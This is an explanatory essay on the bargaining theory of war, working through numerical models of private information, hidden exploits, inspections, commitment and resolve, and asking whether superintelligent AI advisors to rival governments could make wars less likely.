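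Now suppose each country expects its rival to attack unless the rival is vulnerable. A sound country's choice then matters only if its rival is vulnerable. In that case war is worth 0.65 − 0.1 = 0.55 to the sound country, which is better than peace, so it attacks. A vulnerable country still prefers peace, so both countries' expectations are correct. War therefore happens eight times out of nine, whenever at least one country is sound. There is also a peaceful equilibrium, in which each country expects the other to stay at peace and neither has a reason to attack.

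When two sound countries fight in this example, their estimates of their own chances add up to 1.1. The excess of 0.1 is smaller than the combined costs of war, 0.2, so both prefer some settlements to war. They fight because each treats restraint as a sign of weakness and expects the other to do the same. Two excellent forecasters could reason their way to either equilibrium, and the model does not determine which.

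### A rational gamble

Slantchev and Tarar's own explanation of war uses a standard model in which one country makes a single offer and the other accepts it or fights. Suppose A is dissatisfied with its present share of the prize and B must decide how much to offer. A is either strong, with a 0.7 chance of winning a war, or weak, with a 0.4 chance. Only A knows which. Fighting reduces each side's expected payoff by 0.1 of the prize, so a strong A will accept 0.6 or more, and a weak A 0.3 or more.

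B can offer 0.6, which A is certain to accept, or offer 0.3, which A might reject. If B thinks A is equally likely to be strong or weak, the lower offer gets B more on average.

| B's offer | If A is weak | If A is strong | B's average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | A accepts and B keeps 0.4 | A accepts and B keeps 0.4 | 0.40 |
| 0.3 | A accepts and B keeps 0.7 | A refuses, and war is worth 0.2 to B | 0.45 |

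B therefore offers 0.3, and half the time there is a war. Compared with the safe offer, the gamble gains B 0.3 if A is weak and loses it 0.2 if A is strong. It pays as long as the probability that A is strong is below

k = (0.7 − 0.4) / (0.7 − 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.6.

The political scientist Robert Powell named this choice the risk-return trade-off. Both countries are fully rational, and they share a prior because both would have given even odds that A was strong before A learned the answer. B's advisor knows that the low offer carries a 50 per cent risk of war, and recommends it because the chance of better terms is worth that risk.

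Bringing the advisors' estimates close together relative to the costs of war does not guarantee peace. B puts A's chance of winning at 0.55, halfway between 0.4 and 0.7, while a strong A puts it at 0.7. The gap of 0.15 is smaller than the combined costs of 0.2, so the disagreement does not rule out a deal. Both would prefer an offer of 0.6 to war, but B prefers the gamble to either. If war cost each side 0.3 instead, the estimates could never differ by more than half the combined costs, but B would still gamble whenever it thought the chance that A was strong was below one third.

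Slantchev and Tarar call B optimistic when it thinks the chance that A is strong is below the threshold, and A optimistic when it is strong. Under these definitions, war happens exactly when both are optimistic. Fey and Ramsay (2016), in *Mutual Optimism in the Bargaining Model of War*, object that this is true by definition, because the threshold is the point at which B starts to gamble. They also doubt that A can be called optimistic when it knows its true chance of winning. Once B's estimate is below the threshold, greater optimism makes war less likely. If B thinks A has only a 10 per cent chance of being strong, and is right, war follows 10 per cent of the time instead of 50.

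They add that mutual optimism and war no longer match exactly if B has even a tiny amount of private information. When both sides have private information, war can happen even between two countries that are almost completely pessimistic, because the slightly stronger one wants to prove its strength by demanding more.

These are good objections to calling the war a result of mutual optimism, but they are less important for the question of what better advisors would achieve. The war in the model comes from private information under any name, so an advisor that reduced B's uncertainty could reduce the risk. Suppose B's advisor can identify whether A is strong or weak with 90 per cent accuracy. B makes the safe offer if the advisor concludes that A is strong, and the low offer if it concludes that A is weak. The low offer is then wrong one time in ten, and the overall risk of war falls from 50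 per cent to 5 per cent.

Partial improvements in information reduce the risk of war less reliably. If an advisor were right only 55 per cent of the time, B's estimate of the chance that A is strong would stay below the 0.6 threshold whatever the advisor concluded, so B would always gamble and the risk would stay at 50 per cent. Better information can even create a risk where there was none. If B initially thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that A is strong, it makes the safe offer and there is no war. If B then consults an advisor that is right 80 per cent of the time, the advisor will sometimes mistake a strong A for a weak one, and B will make a low offer that A rejects. This will lead to war in 14 per cent of all crises.

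### One more offer

When A refuses 0.3, B learns that A is strong. Both now put A's chance of winning at 0.7, and each knows that the other does. Any share for A between 0.6 and 0.8 would leave both better off than war. B would now offer 0.6 and keep 0.4, which is more than the 0.2 it expects from fighting. But the model allows only one offer, so they go to war even though they agree about who will probably win.

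Fey and Ramsay regard this as a fault in the model. If both countries know they are about to fight and they have a hot line, at least one should want to call with a proposal that the other will accept. Two AI advisors might exchange another offer in a fraction of a second, so it is hard to see why a refusal should lead straight to war.

Slantchev and Tarar answer partly by adding a third type of opponent. If A may be weak, moderate or strong, refusing the lowest offer shows only that A is not weak. B may then prefer to gamble again on an offer that a moderate A would accept and a strong one would refuse. With enough offers, B learns which type A is, but this raises the question of why a weak A would accept the first one.

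Return to the two types, and suppose A knows that refusing 0.3 will bring an offer of 0.6. A weak A will then refuse as well. Its refusal no longer shows that it is strong, and B ends up paying 0.6 to everyone. To make a weak A accept less, a refusal has to carry some risk. Let w be the probability that a refusal leads to war, with an offer of 0.6 following otherwise. A weak A that refuses expects

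0.3w + 0.6(1 − w) = 0.6 − 0.3w,

so B's first offer has to be at least this much for a weak A to accept it. B's average return is then 0.4 + 0.05w.

| Chance that a refusal leads to war | First offer a weak A accepts | Overall risk of war | B's average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0% | 0.400 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 25% | 0.425 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 50% | 0.450 |

B does best when war is certain to follow a refusal, so its advisor would have a reason to disable the hot line or to make a first offer that B could not retract. *Is an Ultimatum the Last Word on Crisis Bargaining?* (Fey and Kenkel, 2019) similarly concludes that a state able to choose from a wide range of bargaining procedures would choose an ultimatum, or another procedure with the same result. But B's gain over the peaceful procedure is only 0.05 of the prize, so even modest reasons for caution could outweigh it.

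A's acceptance can also reveal information. If a weak A accepts 0.45, B learns that A is weak and could try to reopen the deal at 0.3. A weak A that expected this would not accept, so B must be able to commit to its offer. Fey, Meirowitz and Ramsay (2013), in *Credibility and Commitment in Crisis Bargaining*, observe that much of the theory assumes such strong commitments, although scholars of international security doubt that any outside party can enforce agreements between states.

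Slantchev and Tarar also consider a model in which B can always stop a war by making another offer. B makes an offer in each round, and if A refuses, B decides whether to let the war begin or to continue talking. B never lets the war begin, and it never offers A more than A already has. A refuses forever or settles for the status quo, although it would rather fight. B learns nothing from A's refusals, because they carry no risk. Peace again depends on A being unable to attack without B's permission.

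In the more realistic case, both sides can make offers quickly and either can attack at any time. Leventoğlu and Tarar (2008), in *Does Private Information Lead to Delay or War in Crisis Bargaining?*, analyse such a model, although their uncertainty is about the costs of war, not about who would win. A country that dislikes an offer can fight at once or wait one round and make a counteroffer. Suppose it now holds 0.1, could get 0.3 by fighting, and expects a deal worth 0.7 if it waits. If δ is the weight it gives to each round relative to the one before, waiting is worth 0.1(1 − δ) + 0.7δ on average per round. This is more than 0.3 whenever δ is above 1/3.

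The shorter the time between offers, the closer δ is to 1, so fast advisors would easily meet this condition. Leventoğlu and Tarar show that in their model, patient countries can reach a settlement without any risk of war. But equilibria with a risk of war also exist, however patient the countries are. Leventoğlu and Tarar consider these less plausible when patience is high, because they require a strong country to expect no more from waiting than from fighting.

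A country may also lose patience for reasons the model omits. Its rival can use the talks to mobilize or find allies, which gives it a reason to attack early. *The Politics of Delay in Crisis Negotiations* (Dong 2025) argues that states sometimes attack in response to delay because they cannot perfectly tell deliberate stalling from unavoidable delay. Advisors that could answer within seconds would remove some innocent explanations for a long silence. But their governments would still need time to approve an offer, and a rival might not know whether it was waiting for a cabinet meeting or for more troops to arrive.

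### Not knowing what the enemy knows

War is possible even if both sides know the true odds from the start. The political scientist Thomas Chadefaux has pointed out that a side may still be uncertain about what its enemy knows.

Suppose A is again either strong, with a 0.7 chance of winning, or weak, with a 0.4 chance, but this time A makes the demand. Without better information, B thinks there is a two-thirds chance that A is strong. It therefore puts A's chance of winning at 0.6 and will concede up to 0.7. There is a one-in-five chance that B's spies have discovered whether A is strong or weak.

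If A is weak, it could demand 0.5, which B would accept whether or not it knew the truth. Or it could bluff and demand 0.7. A strong A would demand 0.7 too, so the demand gives nothing away. The bluff succeeds if B is uninformed and leads to war if B knows that A is weak. Its expected value to A is

0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62,

which is better than a certain 0.5. A's advisor recommends the bluff, as it would whenever the chance that B knew the truth was less than one half.

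If B does know, it refuses and the two sides fight, even though both advisors had put A's chance of winning at exactly 0.4 all along. Their estimates were equal but not common knowledge, because A's advisor did not know that B's advisor had the right figure. The argument for convergence therefore needs common knowledge even when the estimates are already equal, because A has a reason to bluff until it knows that B has seen through it.

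B could prevent the war by convincing A that B knows the truth. Saying so would not be enough, because an uninformed B would say the same thing to get A to lower its demand. B might have to show A what its spies had found, and A could then identify the spies.

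## Secrets and unequal data

Governments can easily prove some facts about their strength. In September 1862, during the American Civil War, a Confederate army of about 24,000 surrounded a much smaller Union garrison at Munfordville, Kentucky. The Union commander, John Wilder, had already refused to surrender and suspected another bluff, so he asked to see the army. The Confederates let him ride along their lines and count their guns, and he surrendered. Lindsey (2015) tells the story in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* because standard theories of private information would have predicted a battle.

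When proof is this easy to give, B can learn from A's refusal to give it. Suppose A's chance of winning is 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 or 0.7, and only A knows which. If it is 0.7, A will prove it, because B would otherwise treat A as average. Silence then means 0.6 or less, so A will also prove a 0.6, and by the same reasoning a 0.5. If A still stays silent, B can conclude that the chance is 0.4. Economists call this unraveling, and *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) traces it to work that Paul Milgrom and Sanford Grossman published in 1981. It should work for troop numbers, finished ships and treaties with allies.

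Other secrets lose their value once the enemy knows them. An enemy that learns a war plan knows where to put its reserves, and a submarine is safe only while nobody can find it. A software exploit, which uses an unnoticed flaw to break into the enemy's computers, stops working once the enemy fixes the flaw. In 1945 American officials considered demonstrating the atomic bomb to Japan instead of using it by surprise. They decided against it partly because Japan might have moved prisoners of war near the targets or concentrated its fighters on the bombers.

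### A hidden exploit

Suppose A has an even chance of winning a war, or a 0.75 chance if it has found an exploit that would shut down B's air defences. A knows whether it has one. B's advisor gives it a 40 per cent chance of existing, so its best estimate of A's chance of winning is

0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.6.

B's advisor gives A a 0.60 chance of winning, which is 0.15 too low if the exploit exists and 0.10 too high if it doesn't. The estimate is well calibrated, since A would win 60 per cent of the time over many such crises, but it is wrong in each one. B's advisor cannot correct it by reasoning better from the same evidence.

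If each side would lose 0.05 by fighting, whoever wins, A will accept no less than 0.70 when it has the exploit, and B will concede no more than 0.65. A could prove that the exploit exists, but B would then repair the flaw. A's chance of winning would fall back to 0.5 and B would concede at most 0.55, so A does better by keeping the secret and fighting.

Secrets like this also make readiness to fight less informative than it was in the dice game. In a simplified version of Lindsey's model, A can attack by land or by sea, and B can guard against only one. A may have secret landing equipment that makes a sea attack much stronger, and B thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that A has it. The table shows A's chance of winning.

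| A's attack | B guards the land border | B guards the coast |
|---|---|---|
| By land | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| By sea, with the equipment | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| By sea, without the equipment | 0.2 | 0.1 |

A can prove for free whether it has the equipment. If A proves it does, B will guard the coast and they will settle on 0.4 for A. If A proves it doesn't, B will guard the border and A will get 0.2. War again reduces each side's payoff by 0.05. In equilibrium, B guards the border three times out of four when A offers no proof. With the equipment, A expects 0.65 from a surprise attack, so it always fights. Without the equipment, A expects 0.2 from fighting, the same as from settling, and it fights two times in nine.

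War therefore breaks out in 30 per cent of crises, and in two-thirds of those wars A doesn't have the equipment. When B sees that A is ready to fight, it should raise its probability that A has the equipment only from one in ten to one in three. Fey and Ramsay expected at least one side to use the hot line on the brink of war, but in Lindsey's model neither side has a reason to call.

### What a better advisor could infer

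A superintelligent advisor might discover the exploit without A's help, by combining satellite images, procurement records, job advertisements and intercepted messages. Suppose that such traces appear 80 per cent of the time when there is an exploit and 20 per cent of the time when there is none. If B's advisor finds traces, it raises the probability of an exploit from 40 to 73 per cent and puts A's chance of winning at 0.68. If it finds none, it lowers the probability of an exploit to 14 per cent and A's chance of winning to 0.54. When the presence or absence of traces correctly indicates whether there is an exploit, the advisor's error shrinks to 0.07 or less.

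But A's advisor is equally capable and can work out what its rival is looking for. When A has no exploit, it can plant false traces. If traces then appear four times out of five whether or not there is an exploit, B's advisor learns nothing from them, and its estimate stays at 0.6. In 1943 the Allies invented a large army in the eastern Mediterranean and persuaded Germany that it was ready to attack Greece. The deception drew German forces away from Sicily, the real target.

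A can also protect its plan by choosing at random. If it tosses a coin to pick its route of attack, B's advisor can't predict the route by studying A's generals, however well it understands them. It has to observe the coin or the troops. But secret plans don't always make the two advisors' estimates differ. When A had secretly chosen where to attack and B had secretly placed its reserves, both advisors put A's chance of winning at 1/2. An exploit is more likely to make the estimates differ, because A knows that it has an advantage.

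Some weapons are also easier for surveillance to detect than others. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, point out that the great powers could limit large warships between the world wars without any inspections, because the ships took years to build, usually in the open, where spies could see them. Cyber weapons are much harder to observe.

When a rival is good at hiding weapons, failing to find any is weak evidence that it has none. In 2002 American intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq was still pursuing weapons of mass destruction. According to Coe and Vaynman, the agencies relied almost entirely on presumption, because Iraq had hidden such programmes before. In fact, Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996.

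Equally capable advisors may also have unequal data. During the Cold War, American officials believed that their country's openness put it at a disadvantage against the Soviet Union. An advisor that can read the rival country's newspapers, budgets and court records has more evidence than one whose rival publishes none of these.

### Uncertainty that states create on purpose

Two governments that start with no secrets may decide to create some. *Secrecy and War* (Meirowitz and Sartori, 2006) models two states that invest in their armed forces and then bargain. In the model, each state has a reason to keep the other uncertain about its strength, even though this creates a risk of war. *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (Meirowitz and Sartori, 2008) extends the result to a large class of models.

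A small game illustrates the logic. As before, A has a 0.7 chance of winning if it is strong and 0.4 if it is weak, and war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. This time A chooses whether to become strong, which reduces its payoff by 0.1. B can't see the choice and makes a single offer.

1. If B was sure that A had armed, it would offer 0.6. A could then save the cost of arming and still collect 0.6.
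2. If B was sure that A had not armed, it would offer 0.3. A could then arm, refuse the offer and fight, which would be worth 0.5 after paying for the arms.

B can therefore never be sure of either. In equilibrium, A arms with probability 0.6, and B offers 0.6 two times out of three and 0.3 otherwise. War breaks out when A has armed and B makes the low offer, which happens 20 per cent of the time. Both advisors can calculate these probabilities exactly, but B's advisor still doesn't know whether A has armed.

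According to Lindsey, the states in Meirowitz and Sartori's model avoid war if they can perfectly reveal their strength. In this small game, A would always arm and prove it, and B would always offer 0.6. But their expected returns would stay the same, at 0.5 for A and 0.4 for B, because the extra spending on arms would equal the savings from avoiding war.

### Why openness can be dangerous

Rivals could try to remove this uncertainty by admitting inspectors. In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state may secretly arm and the other wants to stop it. For an arms control deal to work, inspections must be likely enough to detect cheating that they deter it, but must not reveal so much that the inspecting state would do better to attack. If inspections reveal nothing except whether a state is arming, some deal is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat. If they also expose the state's weaknesses,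 there may be no level of openness that meets both requirements.

Suppose A and B are equally strong, each holds half of a prize worth 1, and war would do 0.1 of damage to each. If A's inspectors learned enough about B's bases to raise A's chance of winning to 0.65, A could expect 0.55 from war, more than the 0.5 it already holds. B would be right to refuse the inspectors even if it was keeping to the deal.

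Iraq was in a similar position in the 1990s. The office that hid its weapons programmes also ran Saddam Hussein's personal security, so inspectors looking for weapons could learn how to overthrow him. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq therefore obstructed visits to that office and to the presidential palaces even after the programmes had ended, and senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman argue that the 2003 war would not have happened without this conflict between openness and security.

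### AI as a hidden part of power

AI systems that plan campaigns, control drones and search for exploits would be a large part of each side's strength, but they would be difficult to inspect. A satellite can photograph a data centre but can't show what the software inside can do, and the same system might design both medicines and missiles. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the dilemma for governments that want to limit such a technology's military uses without losing its civilian ones. Coe and Vaynman's reasoning implies that inspections must be especially intrusive when a capability is easy to move and resembles civilian technology.

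In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein expects humans and AIs to disagree about who would win a war between them, because AI capabilities are hard to measure. Rival governments would have the same trouble measuring their advisors' capabilities, so each might think its own advisor was better even if the two were equally capable.

A government might not know what its own systems can do. Rationalist theories usually assume that a state knows its own strength, but *War as an Internal Information Problem* (Davis, 2021) examines what happens when it doesn't. If neither side knows how well an AI commander would perform, their advisors can still agree on the odds, but the outcome may surprise both sides.

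Secret progress in AI could also provoke an attack. Debs and Monteiro (2013), in *Known Unknowns*, show that when states can see each other's decisions to invest in arms, the threat of preventive war deters large, sudden shifts in power. If a state might be able to arm undetected, it may be tempted to do so, and its rival may attack without conclusive evidence that it has. A government that suspected its rival of secretly training a much stronger model would likewise have to decide whether to attack without proof.

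### Why an enemy's estimate is hard to believe

The agreement theorem requires only honest estimates, so in principle A could report a number and keep the exploit secret. But A has the motives to mislead that Fearon described. It might report 0.75 when it has no exploit, to get better terms, or 0.5 when it has one, to keep B from looking for the flaw. So B learns little from either number.

In *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy*, Trager (2011) notes that threats a state can make without sacrificing anything sometimes can't change an adversary's beliefs. He also cites Sartori's argument that a state's threats can be credible because it needs to protect its reputation for future bargaining. An advisor with a long record of honest reports might earn a reputation for honesty, but its government would have the most to gain from lying in the most important crisis.

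Engineers might be able to check whether an AI advisor was reporting what it believed, which nobody can do reliably with an ambassador. But A would have to let B's engineers examine a system full of A's secrets. A could also give an honest advisor false information about the exploit before sending the advisor to B.

### Promises made before disclosure

B could promise to concede more if A proves it has an exploit, as a participant in the LessWrong discussion proposed. Suppose war would reduce each side's payoff by 0.05, and B promises A 0.72 if the exploit is real and 0.47 if there is none. Without such a promise, B's best strategy is to offer 0.45 and accept a 40 per cent chance of war.

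| | Expected return without the promise | Expected return with the promise |
|---|---|---|
| A, with the exploit | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| A, without the exploit | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| B, on average | 0.41 | 0.43 |

Both sides do better if B makes the promise and keeps it. But after seeing the exploit and repairing the flaw, B could expect 0.45 from war, which is more than the 0.28 it promised to accept. If A insisted on receiving its 0.72 before showing the exploit, A might take the territory and turn out to have no exploit.

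Cryptography solves a small part of this problem. *Computational Extensive-Form Games* (2015) describes commitment schemes, in which a sender fixes a message without revealing it and can later prove that the message has not changed. A could use one to show that it wrote down its exploit before the talks began. This would not prove that the exploit works or make B concede anything.

### Conditional disclosure

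DiGiovanni and Clifton propose that each side disclose its secrets only if the other has bound itself not to misuse them. In their example, country 2 has either a strong or a weak army, and a weak point in one of two places. Country 1 would gain by attacking the weak point but lose more by attacking the wrong place, so it doesn't attack while it thinks the weak point is equally likely to be in either place. Inspectors sent to assess the army would also discover the weak point, so country 2 may refuse to admit them even if its army is strong, and the two countries may fight.

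The remedy is for each country to hand its decisions to a computer program that can examine the other's program. Country 2's program reveals its secrets only to a program that will accept the agreed settlement and leave the weak point alone. If it faces any other program, it reveals nothing and punishes country 1. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such programs can support any efficient outcome that gives each side at least as much as it could secure while being punished. A peaceful equilibrium is therefore possible, though others may exist.

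Two programs that each simulate the other before choosing a move could continue forever. DiGiovanni and Clifton prevent this by having both programs cooperate unconditionally with a small probability ε. A program that exploits this can gain at most (1 − ε)^(−2) − 1 times the largest payoff in the game, or about 2 per cent of that payoff when ε is 0.01.

The proof assumes a common prior and that the programs control what each country does. An advisor doesn't control its country's actions, because the government can ignore it. Each side would also have to verify that the program it had examined was the one in charge. DiGiovanni and Clifton add that neural networks trained separately may be unable to understand each other's commitments unless their developers coordinate. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) warns that revealing source code may be impractical and that the two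 sides' commitments may be incompatible.

### A joint forecast from secret data

A program's code may contain secrets. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that each AI put a copy of itself in the same secure box, where the copies could examine each other completely but send out only what both sides had agreed to disclose. They also mention secure multi-party computation, cryptographic methods that let several parties calculate a result from their combined data without showing each other the data. Rival advisors could use it to calculate A's chance of winning from everything either side knows.

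The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles provides a physical precedent. The United States devised a sensor designed to show whether a missile leaving a factory was of a banned type, without revealing the technical details of permitted ones.

It is harder to share a forecast without revealing the secrets behind it. If the exploit is the only thing B is unsure of, B can infer from a result of 0.75 that it exists. Suppose B then has an even chance of finding and repairing the flaw before a war. A's chance of winning drops to 0.625, and B will concede at most 0.675. A could have expected 0.70 by attacking without taking part, so it would need binding terms before the calculation began. The result would reveal less if both sides had many secrets, because B couldn't tell which of them had affected it.

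Secure computation also doesn't check that the data are true. A could enter an exploit it doesn't have. The box could test an exploit against B's software if B supplied an accurate copy, but there is no similar test for an army's morale or an ally's promise. The advisors would also need to agree on a model and a prior for turning the data into a forecast. The forecast would leave out the losses each government was willing to bear.

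### Accepting the result of a simulated war

The governments could instead agree to run a simulated war and treat the result as binding. If the simulator is accurate and the winner takes everything, each side's expected return is its true chance of winning, without the costs of war. Both should prefer this to fighting, but the loser may not accept the result, because it would still have the forces that defeat in a real war would have destroyed. If A lost the simulation despite having the exploit, it could still expect 0.70 from a real war.

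A more stable arrangement would be to run the simulation many times and give A a share equal to the fraction of simulated wars that A won. With the exploit, A would receive 0.75 and B would keep 0.25, and both would do better than if they fought. But if the simulation showed B how it had lost, B could repair the flaw and demand new terms. A neutral host could keep the details secret if both governments trusted it and neither could penetrate it.

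Arbitration could also encourage states to arm. *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, 2013) argues that institutions that make war less likely may give states a reason to enter disputes and build up their forces. In the small game about arming, an arbitrator that measured strength perfectly would award A 0.7 if A had armed and 0.4 if A hadn't. Since arming costs only 0.1, A would always arm, instead of 60 per cent of the time.

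### Whether rivals could agree on a remedy

Rivals who know too little about each other to agree on a settlement may also know too little to agree on any of these procedures. B might suspect that A proposed an inspection to learn about B's defences, and A might suspect that B only wanted to find the exploit. They would also have to bargain over the terms.

The promise of 0.72 or 0.47 partly answers this objection. A gains by accepting whether or not it has the exploit, so B learns nothing from its acceptance, and B gains even though it doesn't know which is true. But the gains are small, because the two sides can save only the cost of the war they might otherwise fight. With combined costs of 0.1 and a 40 per cent chance of war, the expected saving is 0.04 of the prize. If B thought there was only a 10 per cent chance of an exploit, it would expect the procedure to save 0.01 and would reject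 the promised terms as too generous. An inspection that exposed anything more valuable than these savings would not be worth the risk. The more strongly B mistakenly believed that A had no exploit, the less need it would see for a remedy.

The governments would find it easier to agree on rules for proving an exploit before either had one to protect. Accepting the rules at that stage would reveal nothing, and their engineers could test the box or the simulator before a crisis. But a government that expected to find more exploits than its rival might still prefer to keep them secret.

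## Estimates of power and estimates of resolve

A government can sometimes prove that it has another division of troops, or even a working exploit, but it can't prove in the same way that it would keep fighting after losing 300,000 soldiers. Even if two advisors shared every military secret and agreed on who would win, each government might still not know how much the other was prepared to lose.

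Material power means the forces, technology, geography and economy that shape each side's chance of winning. Resolve is how much loss a side will accept for what is at stake. In the bargaining model, material power determines p, A's chance of winning, and resolve affects c_A and c_B, each side's costs of war relative to the value it places on the stakes. If B expects a war to do $20 billion of damage, c_B is 0.2 if the disputed province is worth $100 billion to B and 0.05 if it is worth $400 billion, so B is much more resolved in the second case. Advisors could estimate the damage from data on weapons and targets, much as they estimate the odds, but the value of the province depends on what B's government and people want.

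### Why a forecast of victory does not reveal resolve

The return from war is p − c_A for A and 1 − p − c_B for B. Because both depend on p, any evidence B has about p is also evidence about what A would get by fighting. If B's advisor honestly reports a low estimate of A's chances, A's advisor has a reason to lower its own. But c_B appears only in B's return, so learning that B is highly resolved might persuade A to demand less without changing A's expected return from a war decided on the battlefield.

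Two parties have what economists call interdependent values when one party's information affects what an outcome is worth to the other. Otherwise, they have private values. Two companies bidding for an oil field have interdependent values, because each would learn something about the field's worth from the other's geological survey. Two collectors who want a painting for their own walls have private values. Knowing the other's limit would help each collector bid, but it would not change what the painting is worth to them.

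The advisors can therefore exchange estimates and agree on p while A learns nothing more about c_B. B's advisor would put A's chance of winning at 0.5 whether war would cost B 0.01 or 0.4 of the prize.

Governments have sometimes been uncertain about an opponent's resolve but fairly sure of its power, or the reverse. *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (Fey and Ramsay, 2011) gives an example of each. In the 1930s the British Foreign Office knew a fair amount about German armaments but not how far Hitler would go. In 1973 few people doubted that Israel would defend itself, because it had done so in 1967, but Egypt and Syria were unsure how well its army would cope with a surprise attack on two fronts.

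Uncertainty about resolve may be a more common problem than uncertainty about power. Fearon reasoned that if secrets about military strength often mattered, diplomatic records would show leaders concluding from a rival's firmness that their own side was less likely to win. He knew of no clear case, although leaders often revised their views of a rival's resolve. Either leaders were mostly unsure about resolve, or they failed to infer something about strength that a superintelligent advisor would infer.

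### War between sides that agree on the odds

Suppose both advisors correctly put A's chance of winning at 0.5, and this is common knowledge. War would inflict losses of 0.1 on A. B knows what its own losses would be, but A knows only that they are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.4. A makes a single demand, and B either accepts it or goes to war.

1. Let A demand 0.5 + d. B keeps 0.5 − d if it accepts and expects 0.5 − c_B if it fights, so it fights when c_B is less than d.
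2. The probability of war is therefore d / 0.4, or 2.5d.
3. A expects 0.4 from war and gets 0.5 + d from a deal. Its average return is 2.5d × 0.4 + (1 − 2.5d)(0.5 + d), which simplifies to 0.5 + 0.75d − 2.5d².
4. This return stops rising when 0.75 − 5d = 0, so A's best choice is d = 0.15.

A demands 0.65 and offers B 0.35, which is 0.15 less than B's chance of winning. B fights if its cost is below 0.15, which has probability 0.15 / 0.4 = 0.375. The same calculation works for other values of p, with A demanding p + 0.15, as long as that doesn't exceed the whole prize.

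A could have demanded 0.5, which B would always have accepted, but it gambles on the higher demand because that is worth about 0.556 on average. B faced the same risk-return trade-off when it was unsure of A's strength, but here the two sides agree about power. Their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to exactly one, and there is always a range of deals at least 0.1 wide that both prefer to war.

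The result does not depend on these numbers. Fearon proved that, for a broad class of distributions of B's cost, A's best demand carries some risk of war whenever A's own cost is low enough. In this example, the risk disappears only if war would cost A at least 0.4.

Better information about B's resolve would reduce the risk of war. Suppose A's advisor could tell whether B's cost was above or below 0.2. If it was above, A would demand 0.7 and B would accept. If it was below, A would demand 0.55, and B would fight a quarter of the time. The overall risk would fall from 37.5 to 12.5 per cent.

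### What any bargaining procedure can achieve

Real governments can make counteroffers, call in mediators or stall, and a different procedure might avoid the war. Fey and Ramsay use the revelation principle to study every procedure at once. Any equilibrium outcome of a bargaining procedure can also be reached by a simpler one, in which each side reports its private information and has no reason to lie. If no procedure of this simpler kind can guarantee peace, no procedure can. They also assume that agreements are voluntary, so either side can fight instead of accepting less than it expects from war.

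When the two sides agree on p and are unsure only about each other's costs, a peaceful procedure always exists. An arbitrator can award A a share equal to p and leave B the rest, without knowing how resolved either side is. Neither side can do better by fighting, since war would bring it the same share on average, minus its costs.

Uncertainty about strength is harder to deal with. Suppose each country's army is equally likely to be strong or weak, and only that country knows which. A strong army beats a weak one 80 per cent of the time, and equal armies have even chances. A country with a strong army therefore puts its chance of winning at 0.65. If war does 0.1 of damage to each side, that country will insist on at least 0.55.

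A procedure that never leads to war can't give strong countries better terms than weak ones, because a weak country could claim to be strong without risking anything. It would have to give each country at least 0.55, and the two shares would add up to at least 1.1, which is more than there is to divide. So no procedure can guarantee peace here. Fey and Ramsay show that, in general, such a procedure exists only if the combined costs of war reach a threshold, which is 0.3 in this example. A third country could also make peace possible by contributing the missing 0.1 as a subsidy.

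Agreement between advisors about power is valuable because it allows some procedure to keep the peace even if both governments conceal their resolve. Without it, there may be no such procedure when war would do little damage.

The governments might not choose the peaceful procedure, however. Fey and Ramsay prove that if the costs of war might be as low as zero, every procedure that always avoids war gives a highly resolved country the same terms, on average, as a country that would hardly fight at all. So a country can profit from its resolve only where there is some risk of war. In the example with a single demand, A would give up the 0.056 it expects to gain by gambling if it accepted an even split. B would be better off by about 0.12 on average, but it could not always compensate A with a larger share, because if B would lose almost nothing by fighting, it would reject anything much below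 0.5.

### Whether advisors could forecast resolve

An advisor can't observe resolve directly, but it might observe what causes it. In a 2016 book, the political scientist Joshua Kertzer traced resolve to traits that psychologists use to explain willpower in daily life: patience, attitude to risk, concern for honour, and self-control. These traits affect how leaders and citizens weigh what they would lose by fighting and by backing down. Kertzer tested the theory in experiments and on military interventions by great powers from 1946 to 2003.

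Explaining a victory by the winner's greater resolve is circular if the victory is the only evidence of that resolve. In his 2019 talk *Resolve in international politics*, Kertzer reported that resolve helped explain outcomes even when he measured it separately from them. An advisor would need a separate measure like this because it has to make its forecast before the outcome is known.

Some of the causes of resolve show up in experiments with ordinary people. *Resolve, Time, and Risk* (Kertzer 2017) tested how patience and attitude to risk affected public support for military interventions. Among the 317 participants whose results are in the appendix, casualties raised the rate at which people gave up on an intervention by about 32 per cent, with a wide margin of error (7 to 63 per cent). The participants were not losing anyone they knew.

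Some evidence of a government's resolve is also public. McManus found in *Statements of Resolve* that foreign adversaries judge an American president's threats partly by the president's popularity and by the hawkishness of the politicians who could block military action. *Domestic Sources of International Reputation* argues that leaders can gain a reputation for resolve through their choices at home as well as in past crises. An advisor could read every speech, poll and parliamentary vote in a rival country and compare them with how earlier governments behaved under pressure.

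People already estimate resolve, but not very well. In an experiment by Kertzer and two colleagues, Americans judged a country's resolve largely by its military capabilities, stakes, signals and past actions. Members of Israel's parliament interpreted signals much as the Americans did. In a later experiment, groups began with higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and changed them less in response to new information. Lupton, in *Leaders, Perceptions, and Reputations for Resolve*, likewise found that a leader's reputation is hard to change once it has formed.

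People's estimates of a country's resolve also seem to vary with how they feel about it. In *Intuitive deterrence theorists…with feelings?*, Chubb, Yoxon and colleagues (2026) asked 13,051 people in 11 countries in China's region how China would act in a crisis with their own country. People who thought China more powerful expected it to be more resolved, and so did people who disliked it. The survey can't show which view came first, but dislike predicted the answers about as well as perceived power did. A superintelligent advisor would presumably estimate resolve better than these respondents.

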